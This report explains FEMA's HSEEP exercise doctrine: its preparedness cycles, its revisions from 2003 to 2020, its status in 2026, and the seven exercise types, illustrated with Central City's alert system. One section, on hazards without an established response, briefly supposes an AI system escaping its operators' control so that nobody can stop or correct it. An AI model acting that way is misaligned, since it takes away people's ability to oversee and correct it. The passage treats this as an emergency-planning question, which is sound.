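# The Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP): progressive exercises, after-action improvement planning, and hazards without an established response

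## What the exercise program is and how its two cycles work

The Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP) is the common method that the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) publishes for planning, running, evaluating and following up emergency exercises. The current manual, *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)*, is dated January 2020 and replaced a 2013 version. FEMA calls it doctrine, and it comes with templates, a web-based toolkit and a 16-hour training course.

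An archived FEMA page about HSEEP and the National Exercise Program describes HSEEP as guidance "that any organization can use". The word "program" in HSEEP's name is a little misleading, because the calendar of exercises is part of the National Exercise Program, not HSEEP.

HSEEP defines an exercise as an event or activity in which people develop, assess or validate plans, policies, procedures and capabilities, through either discussion or action. Its seven exercise types range from a morning's discussion around a table to a field operation in which several agencies move real crews and vehicles. The definition is broader than the everyday idea of a rehearsal, because people can also hold an exercise to write a plan that does not yet exist. FEMA counts a workshop that produces a new procedure as an exercise, for example.

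### Who uses it, and why FEMA wanted a common method

The best figures on use cover state, local and tribal governments. In a June 2026 notice (Federal Register, 2026), FEMA estimated that 253 of them would submit 471 responses a year on its three HSEEP forms, which cover exercise reports, multi-year preparedness plans and requests for support from the National Exercise Program. The paperwork would take them 14,458 hours, or about 31 hours per response. Some FEMA grants require these filings, so the estimate counts only governments that report to FEMA, and the number of organizations that use the method is probably much larger.

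FEMA's regional offices use the method. FEMA's *Training & Exercise Quarterly Compendium* (2026) for Region 10, which covers the Pacific Northwest and Alaska, lists upcoming events and accompanies the region's multi-year plan and current priority capabilities. Private firms can use the method too. WaterISAC's *FEMA Releases Revised Exercise Program Doctrine* (2020), written for water utilities, describes the 2020 edition as meant for the private sector as well as every level of government. FEMA's course page, *The NSEC Foundation Program*, lists qualified private-sector applicants as eligible. Federal rules have required hospitals to hold exercises since 2016, which gives them a reason to look for a method.

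In a large emergency, a county fire service, a state health department and a chemical plant may have to work together. To practice together, they first have to agree on who writes the scenario, who watches, and what counts as doing the job properly. A common method helps them do this, a benefit FEMA calls "exercise-related interoperability".

FEMA also wants to combine results from different exercises. In the Post-Katrina Emergency Management Reform Act of 2006, Congress ordered the agency to run a national exercise program to test the country's preparedness goal. A 2011 presidential directive then set up a National Preparedness System to track progress at all levels of government. Progress is hard to track when every city reports its exercises in its own format and judges them by its own standard of success.

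### Capabilities, and the risks behind them

An exercise measures a capability, which FEMA defines as the means to accomplish a mission, function or objective by performing related tasks, under specified conditions, to target levels of performance. For example, being able to warn a given number of residents within a given time, at night and with the power out, could count as a capability, whereas just owning a siren does not.

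The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), FEMA's parent department, has a list of 32 core capabilities that it regards as necessary for the country as a whole. DHS's *National Preparedness Goal* (2015) sorts them into five mission areas: prevention, protection, mitigation, response and recovery. For example, mass search and rescue is a response capability and cybersecurity is a protection capability, while planning, public information and warning, and operational coordination belong to all five areas. FEMA tells HSEEP users in public health, transportation and education who work with other capabilities to use those instead. FEMA's *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP) 2020 Revision Information Sheet* (2020) lists this broader meaning of "capabilities" among the changes in the 2020 edition.

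A jurisdiction sets its targets through the Threat and Hazard Identification and Risk Assessment (THIRA), in which it identifies the threats and hazards it faces, assesses their risk, and decides what level of performance it wants from each capability. In the Federal Register notice, FEMA says the findings of such assessments drive everything else in preparedness, from resource requirements to training and exercises. If a jurisdiction leaves a hazard out of the assessment, there is no obvious way for that hazard to enter the rest of the system.

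The national list of core capabilities is also based on an assessment. The findings DHS cites cover hazards including hurricanes, earthquakes, pandemic influenza, dam failures, chemical releases, terrorism and cyberattack. For response and recovery, planners worked in particular from a large earthquake, a major hurricane and an attack with a weapon of mass destruction. DHS says the core capabilities "are not static" and expects to refine them as risks change.

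### The preparedness cycle

FEMA illustrates the doctrine with a chemical spill in a fictional municipality, Central City. One chapter gives a sample exercise objective for the city, and another gives a sample corrective action. FEMA does not connect the two examples, but together they can illustrate how a hazard moves through the larger of the doctrine's two cycles.

That larger cycle is the Integrated Preparedness Cycle. An assessment of threats, hazards and risks feeds it, and it has five steps, which in Central City might go like this:

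1. Plan. The city writes an emergency operations plan with a communications annex, which lays down how staff warn the public.
2. Organize and equip. The city decides which staff will issue warnings and acquires a notification system for them.
3. Train. Those staff learn the annex and practice on the system.
4. Exercise. Staff show that they can take in a report of a spill, draft an alert and send it out within 15 minutes of the first notification, as the annex prescribes.
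5. Evaluate and improve. Evaluators find that the various organizations responding to spills are confused about who does what, and the city schedules a seminar to settle their roles, responsibilities and authorities.

The seminar may well lead the city to rewrite part of its plan, and then the cycle starts again.

Exercising comes fourth because FEMA wants organizations to address the shortfalls they already know about before they run an exercise. By the time Central City's staff are tested, they have an annex to follow, a system for sending the alert and a 15-minute standard to meet.

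In practice, exercise sponsors have often not followed this order. FEMA's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2020) explains why the agency replaced its earlier planning workshop, which covered only training and exercises. Many sponsors had no plan for delivering their capabilities in the scenario they were exercising, and training kept coming up as an area for improvement. Some had evidently reached the fourth step, exercises, without finishing the first, planning. FEMA gave no figures, so the size of the problem is unclear, but the remark is about sponsors in general and the hazards they ordinarily choose.

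### The exercise cycle inside it

The fourth step contains a smaller cycle, the HSEEP cycle, which covers a single exercise from first idea to follow-up. Its phases are design and development, conduct, evaluation, and improvement planning. All four take place within program management, the work of running many exercises over several years.

Program management connects the two cycles. Senior leaders set priorities for several years ahead. In the 2020 edition, these leaders include anyone with the power to make decisions, not only elected or appointed officials. A planning workshop turns the priorities into a schedule called the Integrated Preparedness Plan. Program management also includes securing money and staff and reporting exercise results to the leaders.

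In design and development, a planning team writes exercise objectives based on one or more of the priorities and links each objective to a capability. FEMA has the team do this before choosing a scenario. Central City's objective is about alerting the public quickly. The spill gives staff a reason to issue an alert, but a failing dam would have tested much the same skill.

Conduct is the exercise itself. A discussion-based exercise consists of a presentation and a guided conversation, while an operations-based exercise covers everything that happens between its official start and end.

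Evaluators compare what people did with what they should have done under the current plans, policies and procedures, and then look for the reasons behind any difference. They need that standard before the exercise starts, so FEMA has evaluation begin when the planning team first meets to set objectives. If the city had no annex and no time limit, an evaluator could still record what staff did and how long they took, but would have no agreed basis for judging their performance.

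Improvement planning turns the findings into corrective actions, each with an owner and a deadline. These actions feed the results of the smaller cycle back into the larger one. A corrective action can change a plan, an organizational structure, a piece of equipment or a training course, so it may belong to any of the preparedness steps. Central City's corrective action is a seminar, which belongs to the exercise step because seminars are one of the doctrine's exercise types. A city that stops after writing its report gains whatever its staff learned on the day, but the confusion over roles will remain when the next spill happens.

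### Six principles, and no power to enforce them

Six principles apply to the whole arrangement:

- Senior leaders give direction early and often.
- Risk assessments inform the choice of what to exercise.
- Exercises measure performance against objectives that rest on capabilities.
- A program is progressive, meaning that its exercises grow more complex over time while serving the same priorities, though they need not go through the exercise types in a fixed order.
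- Planners involve the "whole community", FEMA's phrase for businesses, charities, faith groups, schools, news media and private individuals along with every level of government.
- Everyone works from the same methodology.

The last principle is less strict than it sounds. FEMA encourages practitioners to "apply and adapt" the doctrine to their own needs, and repeats the phrase in the chapters on program management, design and conduct. FEMA's *HSEEP Revision Fact Sheet* (2012) had already listed an emphasis on "flexibility rather than compliance" among the main changes then under way.

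According to its 2020 FAQ, FEMA stopped using the term "HSEEP compliant" around 2010 or 2011 and now uses "consistent with HSEEP". The templates are optional. People can earn a certificate for finishing the course, but FEMA does not certify anyone as an HSEEP practitioner.

HSEEP is therefore binding only through other rules, mainly the conditions attached to federal grants. An organization not subject to such rules can ignore HSEEP or use only the parts it likes. This flexibility also allows uses that FEMA did not have in mind, since planners can define capabilities they need that are missing from the national list.

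### Hazards without an established response

Central City's hazard is easy in one respect, because fire departments have dealt with chemical spills for decades. The city has an established response capability, which here means one with a written procedure, a responsible body, and trained people or working equipment. FEMA does not use this phrase but writes of capability gaps, meaning shortfalls against a target, and in principle a gap can be total. But in the ordinary course of the two cycles, people carry out a procedure while evaluators check them against it, so there must be a procedure to follow.

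Some hazards have no established response. The main example below is loss of control of an AI system, in which the system acts outside its developer's or operator's control and nobody can readily stop or correct it. Loss of control is not among the risks that DHS cites as the basis for the core capabilities.

Officials would still have to warn the public and coordinate several agencies, tasks the doctrine treats as useful against a wide range of threats. A Central City that can send an alert in 15 minutes could presumably send one about a runaway AI system, if someone told its staff what to say. Stopping the system would be harder because little capability exists to do it, and a planning team would struggle to name the responsible body, let alone set a time limit. Can a doctrine that measures people against capability targets help with a hazard when nobody yet knows what a good response would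 be, and if so, which parts of it still work?

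## How the doctrine was revised from 2002 to 2020, and where it stands in 2026

The first HSEEP volume was a manual for terrorism exercises funded by federal grants. Later editions extended the method to all hazards and turned many of its requirements into advice. The planning workshop, where officials schedule exercises for the years ahead, also gradually came to cover more subjects.

| Edition | What exercises measure | Planning workshop |
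|---|---|---|
| March 2003, revised May 2004 | Performance of counterterrorism tasks | Exercise Planning Workshop, renamed Exercise Plan Workshop in 2004: exercises only |
| February 2007 | Capabilities on the national Target Capabilities List | Training and Exercise Plan Workshop: training and exercises |
| April 2013 | Core capabilities | Still training and exercises, but with a longer agenda |
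| January 2020 | Core capabilities, or the user's own | Integrated Preparedness Planning Workshop: the whole preparedness cycle |

### A counterterrorism program, 2003 and 2004

After the 1995 bombing of a federal building in Oklahoma City, Congress told the Justice Department to help states and cities prepare for attacks with weapons of mass destruction. The department set up the Office for Domestic Preparedness in 1998 to do this. After the attacks of September 2001, the Homeland Security Act of 2002 moved the office to the new Department of Homeland Security. The office published the first HSEEP volume there, while its website still had a Justice Department address.

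The first HSEEP volume was almost certainly published in March 2003, the date on the cover of the Department of Homeland Security's *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program Volume I* (2003). The office's acting director announced it to state agencies on March 25 of that year as the first document in a series (Mitchell (2003), in *Release of Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program*). The preface to the department's later *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program Volume I* (2007) dates the first volume to 2002, but it may refer to an earlier draft.

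The word "program" suited HSEEP better in 2003 than it does now, because the office then defined it as a program of financial and direct support for state and local exercises. Recipients of that support had to follow the HSEEP method. States had to hold a planning workshop every year. After every tabletop exercise, drill, functional exercise or full-scale exercise under the program, the organizers had to write a report and then a plan for correcting the problems they had found.

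Grant-funded exercises also had to focus on terrorism, so a county that wanted to rehearse for a flood had to find other funding. The office reasoned that emergency services already had effective ways to prepare for natural and manmade disasters, and it wanted to pay for the extra demands of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive attacks.

The first revision, the Department of Homeland Security's *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program Volume I* (2004), kept the terrorism rule but added that readers could adapt the method to natural disasters and technological accidents. It also sorted the seven exercise types into the discussion-based and operations-based groups that FEMA still uses. HSEEP did not replace exercise programs that already had their own regulations, such as those for chemical weapons stockpiles and for radiological emergencies.

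These early years are a partial precedent for exercising against a hazard without an established response. Federal officials believed that cities needed specialized equipment and training for a chemical or biological attack, and supplied both along with the exercises. In 1997 the Defense Department chose 120 of the country's most populous cities for this help. It had finished with 68 of them when the Justice Department took over in 2000. The Office for Domestic Preparedness then supported three exercises in each of the other 52: a tabletop on chemical weapons, another on biological weapons, and a full-scale chemical exercise. Each participating city could also get a one-time grant of $280,000 for training equipment.

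The office started work before national performance standards existed. In 2003 it promised to develop scenarios and performance measures for states to use. A year later it planned to require every state to hold an evaluated terrorism exercise each year, but it still had not chosen the measures. Evaluators could compare participants' actions against local plans, where those existed, but they had no national benchmark.

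The precedent is limited because the federal government could teach the cities the capability they lacked and buy part of it for them. For example, the Army's Pine Bluff Arsenal helped the office train local crews to use detection, decontamination and protective equipment. Facing a hazard that no agency knows how to stop is much harder.

### All hazards and a national list, 2007

In December 2003 President George W. Bush issued Homeland Security Presidential Directive 8, on national preparedness for terrorism, major disasters and other emergencies. It called for a national preparedness goal with measurable priorities and targets, and for a multi-year system of exercises to support that goal. HSEEP was too narrow for this because its rule for grants was limited to terrorism.

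Hurricane Katrina struck the Gulf Coast in August 2005. In its February 2006 review of the federal response, the White House recommended HSEEP as the common exercise method at every level of government. In October 2006, Congress passed the Post-Katrina Emergency Management Reform Act, which required a national exercise program and a national training program. FEMA had to begin the training program within 180 days (6 U.S.C. 748).

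The new HSEEP volumes came out in February 2007. The department quoted the White House recommendation at the start of the first chapter and organized much of the text around the 2003 directive. The act had passed only four months earlier, so it probably did more to secure HSEEP's place in federal policy than to shape the text.

In this edition, the department dropped the terrorism requirement and adopted two national lists, the Target Capabilities List and the Universal Task List. The lists gave planners a shared source for exercise objectives and gave evaluators something closer to the national benchmark they had lacked in 2004. The planning workshop now covered training as well as exercises, because the department did not want jurisdictions to schedule an exercise without considering what training and equipment people would need first.

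The doctrine continued to address terrorism. HSEEP now had five volumes, and the fifth, still a draft, covered exercises in preventing attacks, including intelligence analysis and information sharing.

In the preface, the department said that the fundamentals of design, planning, evaluation and improvement had not changed. In other words, it thought a method written for terrorist attacks would also work for floods and earthquakes with little modification. This is some evidence that the method does not depend on the kind of hazard. However, emergency services already had plans and crews for floods and earthquakes, so extending the method to them did not test whether it works for hazards that lack plans and crews.

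### From compliance to flexibility, 2012 and 2013

The department described the 2007 edition as a national standard, and officials began to ask whether an exercise was "HSEEP compliant". *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program Terminology, Methodology, and Compliance Guidelines*, written when HSEEP was still a set of volumes, argues for such a standard on the grounds that adherence ensures an exercise program follows established best practice and helps different levels of government work consistently.

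FEMA had already stopped using the word "compliant" by the time it published its fact sheet in February 2012. The fact sheet announced an emphasis on flexibility and gave a reason for each of the coming changes. Under the new approach:

- The complexity of an exercise would determine how many planning meetings it needed, and of what kind. A seminar could make do with fewer meetings and a shorter timeline.
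- Sponsors would set their own deadline for the after-action report unless a grant or cooperative agreement set one. FEMA wanted to avoid conflicts between its standard timeline and those agreements.
- A "progressive approach" would replace the older "building-block approach". FEMA thought that the older term implied a fixed climb from one exercise type to the next.
- Planners would consider specific threats, past weaknesses, accreditation standards and outside requirements when they set priorities, as well as the national goal and its capabilities.

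FEMA wanted a more practical tool for planners "across the whole community", which probably made strict compliance harder to justify. A charity or private firm with no federal grant had no duty to comply, and might well have ignored a manual full of requirements that did not fit its work.

In the 2013 edition, FEMA had each organization choose the capability targets and critical tasks for its own exercises, which made results harder to compare. Two counties could both report that they had met their target for warning the public, even if one had allowed 15 minutes and the other two hours. Tracking national progress was one of the reasons for having a common method, and differing targets make that harder.

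Open deadlines are also risky, because a sponsor can delay a report until the people involved have forgotten the details or changed jobs. To partly address this, FEMA encouraged but did not require a "Quick-Look Report" on the most urgent problems within seven days of an exercise.

Demand for HSEEP compliance continued after the policy ended. Government Technology's *Two HSEEP Myths that Continue* points out that people still describe themselves as "HSEEP certified" and that requests for proposals still ask for "HSEEP compliant" reports. An agency that hires a contractor presumably wants a short way to specify good work, and "consistent with HSEEP" is vaguer than "HSEEP compliant".

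FEMA's fact sheet has no data on what compliance had cost or whether it had improved exercises. Without such data, flexibility looks like the better choice for small exercises and for users outside government. Its main drawback is that results are harder to add up across the country.

The new edition came out in April 2013. In 2011, President Barack Obama had issued Presidential Policy Directive 8, which introduced the core capabilities and the National Preparedness System, and FEMA needed a doctrine that used the same terms. FEMA's *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP) April 2013 Revision* (2013) describes how the agency merged the 2007 volumes into one document with six chapters. Core capabilities replaced target capabilities.

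The planning workshop still focused on training and exercises but also covered the wider set of factors that FEMA had announced the year before. FEMA also expanded the role of elected and appointed officials, who would review the draft after-action report and decide which weaknesses needed further action. A new "rolling summary report" would combine the issues and trends from all the exercises in a program so that officials did not have to read each report separately.

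Flexibility remained the theme of the 2013 edition, and Yale New Haven Health's *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP) April 2013 Revision* (2013), a hospital group's summary, calls it the document's "overarching emphasis". FEMA had said in the 2012 fact sheet that it would stop sorting exercises into discussion-based and operations-based types, but the 2020 edition still has both categories, in separate sections.

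### The 2020 edition

FEMA said it wanted the 2020 revision to incorporate lessons from six years of use. No new directive or disaster seems to have prompted it. The National Association of County and City Health Officials (NACCHO) passed FEMA's call for comments on to its members. According to NACCHO's *FEMA Seeks Feedback on Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP) Doctrine*, the first comment round ran from July 1 to August 15, 2019, and FEMA planned a second for the first three weeks of October.

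The second round started late. FEMA took comments on a first draft from October 16 to November 8, 2019, according to NACCHO's *FEMA Seeks Feedback on First Draft of HSEEP Doctrine* (2019). It also held webinars about the feedback it had received. FEMA's *NIMS Alert 03-20* (2020) gives the finished text's release date as February 5, 2020, although the cover is dated January. The whole process took about seven months.

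The biggest change was to the planning workshop. Participants at the new Integrated Preparedness Planning Workshop schedule plans, equipment and improvements alongside training and exercises. FEMA's stated aim was to plan preparedness activities more deliberately over several years. The 2007 edition had set an annual workshop, but it now takes place periodically, depending on the program's needs and the terms of any grant.

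FEMA also removed the Incident Command System as a framework for exercise planning teams. The 2007 edition had modeled the planning team on this system, which is the standard structure US emergency services use to organize command at an incident. FEMA said the change would allow more flexible staffing across the whole community. A school or a software company, for instance, may have no staff who know the system.

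The revision also replaced "elected and appointed officials" with "senior leaders" throughout the text, for a similar purpose. Riecker (2020), an emergency management practitioner, welcomed the change in *NEW*, his comparison of the two editions. He pointed out that elected and appointed officials often take no part in such activities, and that the old phrase left out businesses and nonprofit organizations.

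Most of the remaining changes concern what happens after an exercise. FEMA added methods for analyzing what evaluators observed, including root cause analysis, which looks for the underlying reason for a failure. It also asked that corrective actions be specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound.

This edition was also the first to allow capabilities from outside the national list. FEMA supplies no tasks or targets for them, so a planning team that defines a capability for a new hazard has to write its own.

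### The doctrine in December 2026

The 2020 edition is still in force. In it, FEMA says its National Exercise Division reviews the doctrine "every six years, or as needed". The six years ended in early 2026, and by December the 2020 edition was about as old as the 2013 edition had been when FEMA replaced it. By the same point in the previous cycle, FEMA had completed two rounds of public comment.

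There is no public sign of a similar review or a new edition this time. In January 2025, FEMA's HSEEP web page still listed February 2020 as the date of the latest revision. The agency may have begun a review internally, and the phrase "or as needed" gives it some freedom over timing. It could also review the text and decide not to change it.

FEMA appears to expect people to go on using HSEEP. Its *New Courses Added for FY 2026* includes a simulation course for people with one to three years' experience of exercises that follow HSEEP guidelines, and a four-hour online workshop on managing an exercise program. In June 2026, the agency published a Federal Register notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), requesting public comments on its HSEEP forms.

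FEMA is also revising its 2023 manual for radiological emergency preparedness. CBRNE Central reports that the agency invited comments on the manual and expects to publish a draft for comment in summer 2027 and the final version by December of that year. So FEMA can still organize a public review of exercise guidance, at least for that program.

One possible reason for the delay is that the policies behind HSEEP may change. In March 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14239, on state and local preparedness. According to the Natural Hazard Mitigation Association's *Agency and White House Updates*, the order called for a review of national response policies within 240 days, or by November 2025, and for a move away from the all-hazards approach. HSEEP has covered all hazards since 2007 and refers throughout to the national preparedness goal and system. If those are about to change,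 FEMA would have reason to wait before rewriting the doctrine, though it has not publicly said so.

In slides from May 2026, the Nevada Office of Emergency Management (2026) listed 118 days of shutdowns at the Department of Homeland Security, cuts to FEMA's response force, and changes in FEMA's leadership. During the shutdowns, online training stopped and communication with the states declined. The Nevada office gave no figures for the staff cuts and did not mention the National Exercise Division, so it is unclear whether the team that maintains HSEEP has lost staff.

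The same slides summarize the May 7 report of the FEMA Review Council, a body set up to assess the agency. The council made ten recommendations, with 150 action items. Nevada officials concluded from the report that states should expect to manage their own disasters, with FEMA's help "only for truly significant events". If that happens, states will rely more on their own plans and on agreements with their neighbors. They would then have more use for a common exercise method, but FEMA may have fewer people to maintain one.

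In August, Edwards (2026) reported in *Cameron Hamilton Sworn In as FEMA Administrator* that Hamilton had taken office. Any new edition of the HSEEP doctrine would probably appear under him. For now, planners have to work from a text that FEMA finished before the COVID-19 pandemic reached most of the United States and before the public release of ChatGPT.

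## The seven exercise types and the progressive approach

HSEEP's seven exercise types fall into two groups. In discussion-based exercises (seminars, workshops, tabletop exercises and games), people talk or make decisions but don't deploy anything. In operations-based exercises (drills, functional exercises and full-scale exercises), they respond in real time, even if only by making a phone call. FEMA recommends discussion-based exercises for learning about plans or writing new ones. Operations-based exercises are for checking whether plans work, who does what, and which resources are missing.

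The table below summarizes the seven types. FEMA explicitly states a prerequisite only for drills. The other entries in the third column are inferences from its descriptions of each type's purpose and format.

| Type | Purpose | Needed beforehand | What players do | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seminar | Introduce people to plans, authorities, resources or ideas | A topic and speakers who know it | Mostly listen to talks, panels or case studies | A report on the discussion and any open issues |
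| Workshop | Produce a plan, policy, procedure or agreement | A specific issue, a clear idea of the product, and the people it affects | Work in small groups and look for consensus | The product, such as an emergency plan or a mutual aid agreement |
| Tabletop exercise | Talk through the response to a scenario | A scenario, an experienced facilitator and usually a plan to discuss | Work through problems that the facilitator poses | Suggested changes to plans and procedures |
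| Game | Explore decisions and their consequences | Rules, data and strategies to try out | Make choices, often in two or more teams, and deal with the results | Findings about plans, key decisions and resource needs |
| Drill | Check or practice one function in one organization | Clearly defined plans, procedures and protocols, and a standard to meet | Carry out the task itself | Evidence on whether the procedure works and whether staff need more training |
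| Functional exercise | Test how several functions work together under pressure | Established plans, and the staff who would manage a response | Manage a response in real time while the field is simulated | An assessment of management and coordination |
| Full-scale exercise | Test a response that involves several organizations | Plans, crews, equipment, a site and safety arrangements | Move real people and equipment | An assessment of plans and resource needs |

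Any of the seven exercise types can lead to an after-action report and improvement plan, which records the findings and lists corrective actions.

A seminar is close to ordinary teaching, and the audience usually gives little feedback. FEMA's student manual for its HSEEP course, *L0146* (2021), recommends adding a way for people to raise concerns, because they may know things that the plan's writers did not. A workshop can look like a tabletop exercise, with a scenario and slides, but the participants have to write something. Planners also use workshops to prepare later exercises. According to the 2007 *HSEEP Volume I*, they often settled the objectives, scenario and evaluation criteria this way.

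### Three pairs that are easy to confuse

Tabletop exercises and games both put people in a room with a scenario, but they differ in what happens after someone makes a decision. Suppose Central City's players decide to identify a spilled chemical before warning residents. In a tabletop exercise, they discuss whether waiting is wise, and the facilitator moves on to the next problem. In a game, the rules or a computer model determine how far the gas spreads while they wait, and the players must deal with the result.

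The distinction between tabletops and games was sharper in 2007. *HSEEP Volume I* describes a basic tabletop, in which the scenario stays fixed, and an advanced one, in which a controller changes it with scripted messages. Players solve problems slowly in both. In a game, players' decisions affect the course of events. The 2020 edition also allows designers to script the consequences in advance, which brings games closer to advanced tabletops. Different choices can still lead to different consequences, as in *L0146*'s example of controllers who follow a flow chart that branches at each decision.

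A drill covers a single operation in a single organization. For example, it can show whether a duty officer is able to log in to the notification system, write an alert and send it. The organizers simulate command and coordination or leave them out. In a functional exercise, managers actually coordinate with each other, usually from an emergency operations center, while exercise staff simulate the work in the field. This shows whether the right information reaches the duty officer in time.

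The U.S. Department of Energy's *Emergency Management Drill Program* (2023), a procedure for the Hanford nuclear site in Washington State, uses the word "drill" differently from HSEEP. It includes "tabletop drills", which would be a contradiction under HSEEP. Anyone who compares records from different agencies therefore needs to check what people did as well as what the exercise was called.

Functional and full-scale exercises differ mainly in whether crews and equipment move. In a functional exercise, exercise staff might phone the operations center and pretend to be firefighters at the scene. In a full-scale exercise, firefighters drive to a site and perhaps decontaminate actors playing victims. The number of participants doesn't reliably distinguish the two types, since a functional exercise that links ten operations centers could easily involve more people than a full-scale exercise in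 a small town.

Some parts of a full-scale exercise are still simulated. Fire Engineering's *The Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* has a photograph of a smoke machine imitating an ammonia leak from a delivery truck. The organizers used a different type of cargo tank because they could not get the correct one. FEMA tells organizers to monitor the safety of props, which can be dangerous.

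Some exercises combine several types. In *L0146*, FEMA advises planners of these exercises to describe what they are combining and why, and to "avoid getting hung up" on the terminology.

### An example: Central City's alert system over two years

Central City's public alert system can show how the exercise types build on one another. The city, the objective of sending an alert within 15 minutes, and a corrective action come from FEMA, and the rest is hypothetical.

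Suppose the city has just bought a new notification system. Its emergency plan has a communications annex, but nobody has updated the annex to cover the system. The city might then hold the following exercises:

| Month | Exercise | Participants and length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seminar | 40 people from city departments, schools, a hospital and a chemical plant; half a day | A list of open questions, including who can approve an alert at night |
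| 3 | Workshop | 18 people from the same organizations; one day | A draft annex with a 15-minute limit, message templates, and authority for the duty officer to approve alerts |
| 6 | Tabletop exercise | 14 players from the fire, police, dispatch and emergency management offices; three hours | A correction to the annex, because fire and dispatch each expected the other to call the duty officer |
| 8 | Game | Two teams of five; four hours | A new rule that the duty officer can send a first warning before anyone identifies the chemical |
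| 11 | Three drills | One duty officer from each shift; 30 minutes each | Times of 24, 14 and 12 minutes, and a repeat drill for the officer who missed the limit |
| 17 | Functional exercise | 30 managers and six simulators; four hours | An alert in 14 minutes, but conflicting advice to schools from the police, so the city adopts a shared script |
| 24 | Full-scale exercise | 150 people, including fire crews and mock victims, with a water-filled tanker; one day | An alert in 13 minutes, but confusion at the scene about which organization does what |

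The later exercises depend on the results of the earlier ones. For example, the workshop sets the time limit that evaluators apply in the drills, and the tabletop exercise settles who calls the duty officer before anyone has to do it under pressure.

Different exercise types also reveal different problems. The misunderstanding between fire and dispatch came out because both were in the same room. A drill would have missed it, because each drill began when the duty officer's phone rang. But the officer who took 24 minutes had an expired password, which nobody at a tabletop exercise is likely to think of.

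Between months 8 and 11, the city formally adopts the annex, gives every duty officer an account on the system, and trains them to use it. These steps are not exercises, but they are among the most important. *L0146* includes a question for planners about whether a new plan, procedure or team needs training before they validate the capability.

In FEMA's example, the city returns to a seminar after the full-scale exercise as a corrective action. A seminar is the simplest of the seven types, but it is a sensible choice here because people who disagree about their roles need an explanation more than another field exercise.

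Taking two years over one alert system may be reasonable, because the same few people probably also have to prepare for floods and power cuts. *L0146* warns against an "overly aggressive" multi-year schedule and recommends adequate time for exercises to become more complex, but it does not specify an interval.

### What the progressive approach assumes

FEMA describes a progressive approach in which each exercise builds on the last and tests the capabilities tied to the program's priorities. Several other statements in the doctrine show how much of a capability must already exist.

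The requirement is clearest for drills. FEMA says that clearly defined plans, procedures and protocols "need to be in place" and that evaluators measure results against established standards. Drills can evaluate new procedures, but someone must have written them first. In 2007, *HSEEP Volume I* listed developing new procedures among the common uses of drills, but the 2020 edition no longer does.

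In a functional exercise, staff apply "established plans, policies, and procedures under crisis conditions". Evaluators compare the staff's actions with those plans and with standard practices "if applicable". That qualification might allow for an exercise without an established plan, but it may refer only to standard practices.

FEMA has loosened its description of full-scale exercises. *HSEEP Volume I* described them as focusing on plans developed in discussion-based exercises and honed in smaller operations-based ones. The 2020 edition says only that the plans "may have been developed" that way. A city would still need a plan, but it could therefore use one from its state government or a neighboring city.

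FEMA's rule that organizations "address known shortfalls prior to exercising capabilities" is best read as covering exercises that test a capability, not those that help create one. Read literally, the rule would apply to all seven types, so a city would need an emergency plan before it could hold a workshop to write one. FEMA surely does not mean this, since it lists emergency plans among the products of workshops.

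The rule makes sense when read that way. If Central City knows that its night-shift officers have no accounts on the notification system, it does not need a 2 a.m. drill to learn that they cannot send an alert. A possible exception is an exercise that shows leaders how serious a known problem is and persuades them to pay for a solution. FEMA does not discuss this case, although it lists changing people's perceptions as one purpose of tabletop exercises.

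Discussion-based exercises generally assume less. FEMA recommends seminars as a starting point for organizations developing plans, and one goal for participants is to "set objectives for future capabilities". Players in a game can evaluate potential strategies as well as existing ones. An organization facing a hazard that has no established response can therefore use several of the seven types within HSEEP doctrine, though it may not learn much from them.

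FEMA does not insist on a fixed order of exercise types. This is compatible with the requirements for drills and full-scale exercises if organizations can choose the order while still meeting the requirements of each. A city with a sound annex and trained staff could start with a drill. It could also make its exercises harder without changing type, for example by holding a tabletop for one department, then one for five, and then one in which the notification system fails.

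### No test for moving to the next type

FEMA gives organizations no test, such as a minimum score or number of successful drills, of whether they are ready for a more complex exercise. In the 2020 edition, the type of exercise depends on its purpose. A discussion-based exercise may be appropriate for discussing a new plan, and an operations-based exercise may be appropriate for assessing whether responders can carry it out.

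The 2007 edition came a little closer. *HSEEP Volume I* gives three factors for choosing an exercise type: the capabilities an organization wants to validate, the training and exercises it has already completed, and the resources it has for the exercise. The second factor at least made planners look at their record, but an organization could have completed a drill and done badly in it.

Fire Engineering describes a series of increasingly complex exercises that continues until fire departments "achieve mastery". Mastery would give the series an end point if planners could agree on what it meant. The 2020 edition of HSEEP also describes exercises of increasing complexity but does not mention mastery.

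Planners can set their own tests for when to move to the next exercise. Central City might require formal adoption of the annex before the drills, and hold its functional exercise only after a duty officer from every shift has sent a test alert within 15 minutes. Such tests take little effort and would catch the most obvious cases of an organization moving on too soon.

A general FEMA rule that cities must meet every capability target before moving on to the next type of exercise would be harder to justify. *L0146* explains that these targets describe the performance a community aspires to, not what it can do now. Under such a rule, a city might never reach a full-scale exercise and would miss problems that only that exercise can reveal. Staff also change jobs, so a city that passed a test in spring might fail it by autumn.

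### Skipping steps, or never leaving the tabletop

The doctrine doesn't prohibit skipping exercise types, and sometimes this does no harm. Even under the older building-block approach, an organization could run any type on its own. Central City could probably have skipped its game, since a good tabletop discussion might have produced the same rule about early warnings. A city that sent a real alert during a flood last month may have little to learn from an alert drill.

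Skipping a step does more harm when a later exercise depends on it. Suppose Central City had gone straight from its workshop to the full-scale exercise, and the alert had taken 40 minutes. The cause might have been the expired password, the misunderstanding between fire and dispatch, or both, and evaluators would have had to work out which afterward. About 150 people would have spent a day finding problems that a three-hour discussion and a half-hour drill could have found. The late alert would also have disrupted the rest of the exercise.

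It is unclear how often organizations skip steps. FEMA remarked on sponsors without plans, and Riecker complained that organizations often ignored the training part of their multi-year plans or put little effort into it. These are general impressions, and they do not show how much worse the exercises were as a result.

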